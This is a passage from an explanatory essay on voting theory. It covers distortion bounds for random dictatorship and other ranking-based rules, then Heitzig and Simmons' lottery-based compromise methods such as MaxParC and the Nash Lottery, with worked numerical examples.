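Anshelevich and Postl's bound falls when support is less lopsided. If every option that anyone ranks first has at least a fifth of the first places, people's expected total distance from the drawn option is at most 2.6 times their total distance from the best option. The bound also falls when people are much closer to their favourite than to anything else. When a committee of n people chooses one of its own members and everyone's favourite is themselves, the bound is 2 − 2/n.

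### How other rules compare

An example with two people shows that every rule based on rankings must sometimes fall short of the best outcome. Suppose Ann prefers a and Bob prefers b. If Ann lives at a and Bob lives about halfway between the options, one kilometre from each, their total distance is 1 kilometre to a and 3 to b. If Bob lives at b and Ann lives halfway, the totals are reversed, but the rankings are the same. A planner who doesn't use chance may therefore choose the option with three times the smallest total distance. A fair coin gives twice the smallest total on average in both cases. Any other lottery does worse in one of them, so no rule based on rankings can have a distortion below 2.

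Some rules that don't use chance always choose an option whose total distance from the people is at most three times that of the best option. Fatih Kizilkaya and David Kempe proposed a simple one, Plurality Veto, in 2022. Each option starts with one point for every person who ranks it first. People then take turns removing one point from their least favorite option that still has points. The last option with any points left wins.

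*Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) gives a short proof much like the one for random dictatorship. If c is the winner and person v removes a point that person u gave to u's favourite, then v likes c at least as much as u's favourite, because c still has points at that stage. The distance from v to u's favourite through o is at most yᵥ + 2yᵤ, so c is no farther than that from v. Everyone gives one point and removes one, so the distances from everyone to c add up to at most Y + 2Y = 3Y.

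By this measure, a large group gains almost nothing from random dictatorship that it couldn't get without chance. Random dictatorship's advantages are that it needs only each voter's first choice and that nobody gains by lying about it. Under Plurality Veto, voters can sometimes gain by lying, by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

A group that uses chance can do better than 3, but only if it sometimes chooses an option that nobody ranks first. Seddighin and Seddighin show why with an example in which n people live on separate roads that meet at a central point. Each person lives 1 kilometre from the centre, and their favourite option is 1 kilometre further out along the same road. Everyone's second choice is at the centre, and their distances to it add up to n kilometres. Each favourite is 1 kilometre from its supporter and 3 from everybody else, a total of 3n − 2. Any lottery over favourites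 therefore gives a total distance 3 − 2/n times that of the centre.

Together with the random dictatorship theorem, this means that if a group with three or more options requires both strategy-proofness and ex post efficiency, the cost of its choice is almost three times the lowest possible cost in the worst case.

In *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) found the first rule whose distortion always stays clearly below 3. The rule mixes maximal lotteries with a random dictatorship in which the person drawn chooses from a shortlist based on pairwise votes. Maximal lotteries alone have a distortion of 3, but they come close to it only if nearly half the people live very near the best option, and this random dictatorship does well in those cases. A suitable mixture has a distortion below 2.753.

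Researchers lowered this figure three times in 2026. *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* lowered it to 2.5, *Draw, Then Draw* to 2.1441, and *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* to 2.1248. The last paper uses a rule related to maximal lotteries. In the simplest version, one party draws several options from a lottery, a challenger names one more, and a random voter picks their favorite. The group uses the lottery that does best against every challenger.

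Little room for improvement remains. Researchers had long conjectured that some rule would achieve a distortion of 2, but *On the Randomized Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2021) presented a case in which every rule has a distortion of at least 2.063. Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan raised this lower bound to 2.1126, which *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) still gives as the best known.

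| Kind of rule | Best distortion achieved | Proven lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random dictatorship | 3 − 2/n | 3 − 2/n |
| Rules without chance | 3 | 3 |
| Lotteries over at most two options | Very slightly below 3 | 7/3 |
| All rules based on rankings | 2.1248 | 2.1126 |

### Losses without distances

These bounds depend heavily on the assumption that a person's dissatisfaction with an option is their distance from it. Suppose 100 people each have a different favourite, worth 0.51 to them, and all value the same compromise at 0.49 and everything else at 0. The compromise has a total value of 49 and any favourite only 0.51, so random dictatorship achieves about 1/96 of the best total. Distances rule this case out because if Ann and Bob both live near the compromise and Bob also lives near his favourite, his favourite can't be far from Ann.

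If no option has a negative value to anyone, uniform random dictatorship in a group of n people still achieves, on average, at least 1/n of the highest possible total value. Each person has a 1/n chance of being drawn, and then gets at least as much as they would have from the option with the highest total. But in a large group this guarantees very little.

Other rules based on rankings also do much worse without distances. Charikar and colleagues report that even if each person's utilities add up to one, the best possible guarantee worsens in proportion to the square root of the number of options, or to the square of that number for rules that don't use chance.

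*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train AI models for people who disagree. It proves that if outcomes can have negative value and more than one person's welfare counts, random dictatorship can't guarantee any positive share of the highest possible total welfare, whatever the weights in the draw. In the paper's example, strong opposing interests cancel out in the total, leaving only a weak interest that everyone shares. The draw largely ignores this shared interest, so the loss is very large as a share of the highest possible total but small compared with what individuals have at stake.

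### The draw as a fallback

In the example with the roads, everyone would prefer the option at the centre to the draw. In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) proposed a method that lets a group act on such a preference. Each voter secretly names a favourite and a compromise. If everyone names the same compromise, it wins. Otherwise, the group draws one ballot at random and adopts the favourite named on it.

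Suppose 55 voters like A best, 45 like B best, and all of them value the compromise C at 80:

| | A | B | C | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each of the 55 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 55 |
| Value to each of the 45 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 45 |
| Total | 5,500 | 4,500 | 8,000 | 5,050 |

If everyone else names C as the compromise, a voter gets 80 by naming it too. Naming anything else triggers the draw, which is worth only 55 or 45 to them. Nobody gains by refusing, so unanimous consent is an equilibrium. Voters also gain nothing by lying about their favourite, because that part of the ballot matters only if the draw takes place.

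No group of voters can do better by acting together. Any group smaller than the whole electorate can only replace C with a random draw, which all its members like less. The whole electorate can't find a lottery that both sides prefer to C, because C has a combined value of 160 to an A supporter and a B supporter, while A and B each have a combined value of 100 to them.

This works only if the fallback is a draw, because each side then risks losing the draw if it refuses to compromise. If the group settled disagreements by majority vote, the 55 could refuse and get A. If it kept the status quo, anyone who liked the status quo best could refuse and get their way.

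Each side consents only if C is worth more to it than its own chance of winning. A faction of 55 per cent needs a compromise worth more than 55, and a faction of 90 per cent needs one worth more than 90. So the method elects only compromises that everyone finds at least as good as the draw, which may exclude the option with the highest total value.

Jobst Heitzig overlooked this when he announced the method on a mailing list, writing that it solves the problem of electing C whenever C has the highest total utility. Suppose the 55 value C at 50 and the 45 value it at 95. C's total is then 7,025, well above the 5,500 for A, yet the 55 prefer the draw and will refuse the compromise.

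He was more clearly right about options that lie in a space where cost is the *square* of distance. If everyone's ideal point is an option, the average of these points has the lowest total cost. It also costs each person less than the draw does on average, and the difference is the variance of the ideal points. For example, if half the group wants to spend 0 and the other half 10, spending 5 costs everyone 25, while the draw costs everyone an average of 50.

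This method isn't strategy-proof, because the best compromise for a voter to name depends on what the others will name. Gibbard's theorem on ex ante efficiency therefore doesn't apply to it. But the ballots can show that everybody prefers C to the draw, which rankings don't show.

Requiring all voters to name the same option is also a weakness. If at least two voters name something other than C, no single voter can bring about unanimity, so the draw is an equilibrium too. Heitzig and Simmons assume that voters can talk beforehand, in which case they all have a reason to settle on C.

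When several compromises are available, Heitzig and Simmons suggest that voters also rate every option. The group picks one of the proposed compromises at random and adopts it if everyone rates it at least as highly as the lottery over favourites. Given the other ballots, honest ratings are best for a voter, because ratings only decide between that compromise and the lottery. But voters may gain by naming a more extreme favourite, since a worse lottery makes others more willing to accept a compromise.

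### One holdout

Requiring unanimity gives every voter a veto. Suppose one of B's supporters values C at only 40. This voter prefers the draw, which is worth 45 to them, and can force it by naming B as the compromise. They gain 5, while each of A's supporters loses 25 and each of B's other supporters loses 35. A mistake can also force the draw. If each of 100 voters independently had a one per cent chance of marking the wrong compromise, the group would reach unanimity only 37 per cent of the time.

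The method therefore helps with some of the losses that distortion measures, such as the one in the roads example, where everyone gains from the compromise. It doesn't help when 99 people live at a and the last lives just closer to b, because that person slightly prefers a one per cent chance of b to having a for certain. The same can happen with any method that lets each of n people assign a 1/n chance to an option of their choice.

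Relaxing the unanimity requirement can stop a single holdout from spoiling a compromise for everyone else. In another version from the same paper, voters state how large a share of the electorate must support a compromise before they will support it too. If the other 99 voters all set this threshold at 99 per cent, C gets a 99 per cent chance and the holdout's favourite, B, gets 1 per cent.

### Consent that depends on others

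Once a compromise can survive some refusals, people who like it may refuse it to get a better deal. The conditional utilitarian rule, which picks the most widely approved option on a randomly drawn ballot, has this problem. If all 100 voters approve C as well as their favourite, C wins for certain. If 44 of B's supporters withdraw their approval of C, it still has 56 approvals to A's 55, so every A supporter's ballot still selects C. C now wins with probability 56 per cent and B with 44 per cent. This is worth 88.8 to each of B's supporters but only 44.8 to each of A's, who would have done better in a plain draw.

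Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, responded with *MaxParC* (Maximal Partial Consensus), a method in which voters rate every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 2 means that the voter approves the option if fewer than 2 per cent of voters don't approve it. To work out who approves an option, the group sorts the ballots from the lowest rating of that option to the highest and finds the first ballot whose rating is higher than the percentage of ballots with lower ratings. That voter and everyone with the same or a higher rating approve the option. The group then applies the conditional utilitarian rule.

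Suppose the holdout rates C at 0 and the other 99 voters rate it at 2. Only one per cent of ballots rate C below 2, so all 99 approve C, and it wins with probability 99 per cent. If another of B's supporters also rated C at 0, two per cent of ballots would rate it below 2, the other 98 approvals would lapse, and the group would return to the draw. The value of the result for that voter would fall from 80.2 to 45, so the voter does better to keep supporting C.

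Voters still have to choose their ratings with care. A's supporters are better off with C than with the draw as long as no more than 31 of B's supporters hold out, so they might rate C at 32 to keep the agreement from collapsing. But then 31 of B's supporters could safely withdraw and raise the value of the result for themselves to 86.2. The lower A's supporters rate C, the less they can be exploited this way, but the fewer sincere objections it takes to make the agreement collapse.

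*Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) compares MaxParC with the *Nash Lottery*. Random dictatorship maximises the product of everyone's chances of getting their favourite, while the Nash Lottery maximises the product of their expected ratings, so it also takes compromises into account. In the case of the 55 and the 45, C is certain to win if everyone rates honestly. Moving one percentage point of probability from C to A would raise the expected ratings of the 55 by a quarter of a per cent each but lower those of the 45 by one per cent each, so the product would fall.

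More generally, C wins for certain if A's supporters rate it at 55 or more and B's at 45 or more, because each side then finds C at least as good as the draw. The Nash Lottery can also produce a bargain when one side would reject C outright. In the earlier case, Ann values the compromise at 0.9 and Bob values it at 0.2. The Nash Lottery then chooses the compromise with probability 62.5 per cent and Bob's favourite otherwise. This is worth about 0.56 to Ann and 0.5 to Bob, so Bob does as well as in a coin toss and Ann does better.

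But voters would find this method hard to check, because finding the best lottery requires a computer. Raising one option's rating can also increase another option's chances. MaxParC avoids both problems and usually leaves less to chance.

### What the compromise methods achieve

Heitzig and Simmons (2010) simulated groups whose members all support the most widely acceptable compromise if they prefer it to the draw. With 100 voters and three options on a line, the groups achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement in total utility over the draw. With 24 options, they achieved three quarters, because a good compromise was more likely to be available. The simulations assumed that everyone cooperated, so they show what a group could gain but don't measure how often people would cooperate.

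The 2020 paper reports more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, in which some voters were honest and others voted strategically. On a scale from 0 per cent for a voter's least preferred option to 100 per cent for their favourite, average satisfaction was 57 per cent under random dictatorship, 61 per cent under both MaxParC and the Nash Lottery, and about 67 per cent under several majoritarian methods, including ordinary plurality voting. Allowing for compromise therefore closed less than half of the gap between random dictatorship and these majoritarian methods. Under MaxParC, the most likely option had an average probability of about 65 per cent, so chance still played a large part.

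In an experiment, Heitzig and colleagues also had people recruited online choose between MaxParC and plurality voting as a way to allocate money. A sizable fraction preferred MaxParC, but those in the majority strongly preferred majoritarian voting.

The case of the 55 and the 45 suggests why. Plurality voting gives A's supporters 100, while the best they can expect from a fair compromise is 80, so a faction that knows it has a majority gives up 20 by agreeing to the compromise method. But someone with a 55 per cent chance of being on the winning side in each future decision can expect only 55 from plurality voting. The best time to propose the compromise method is therefore before people know which decisions they will face.
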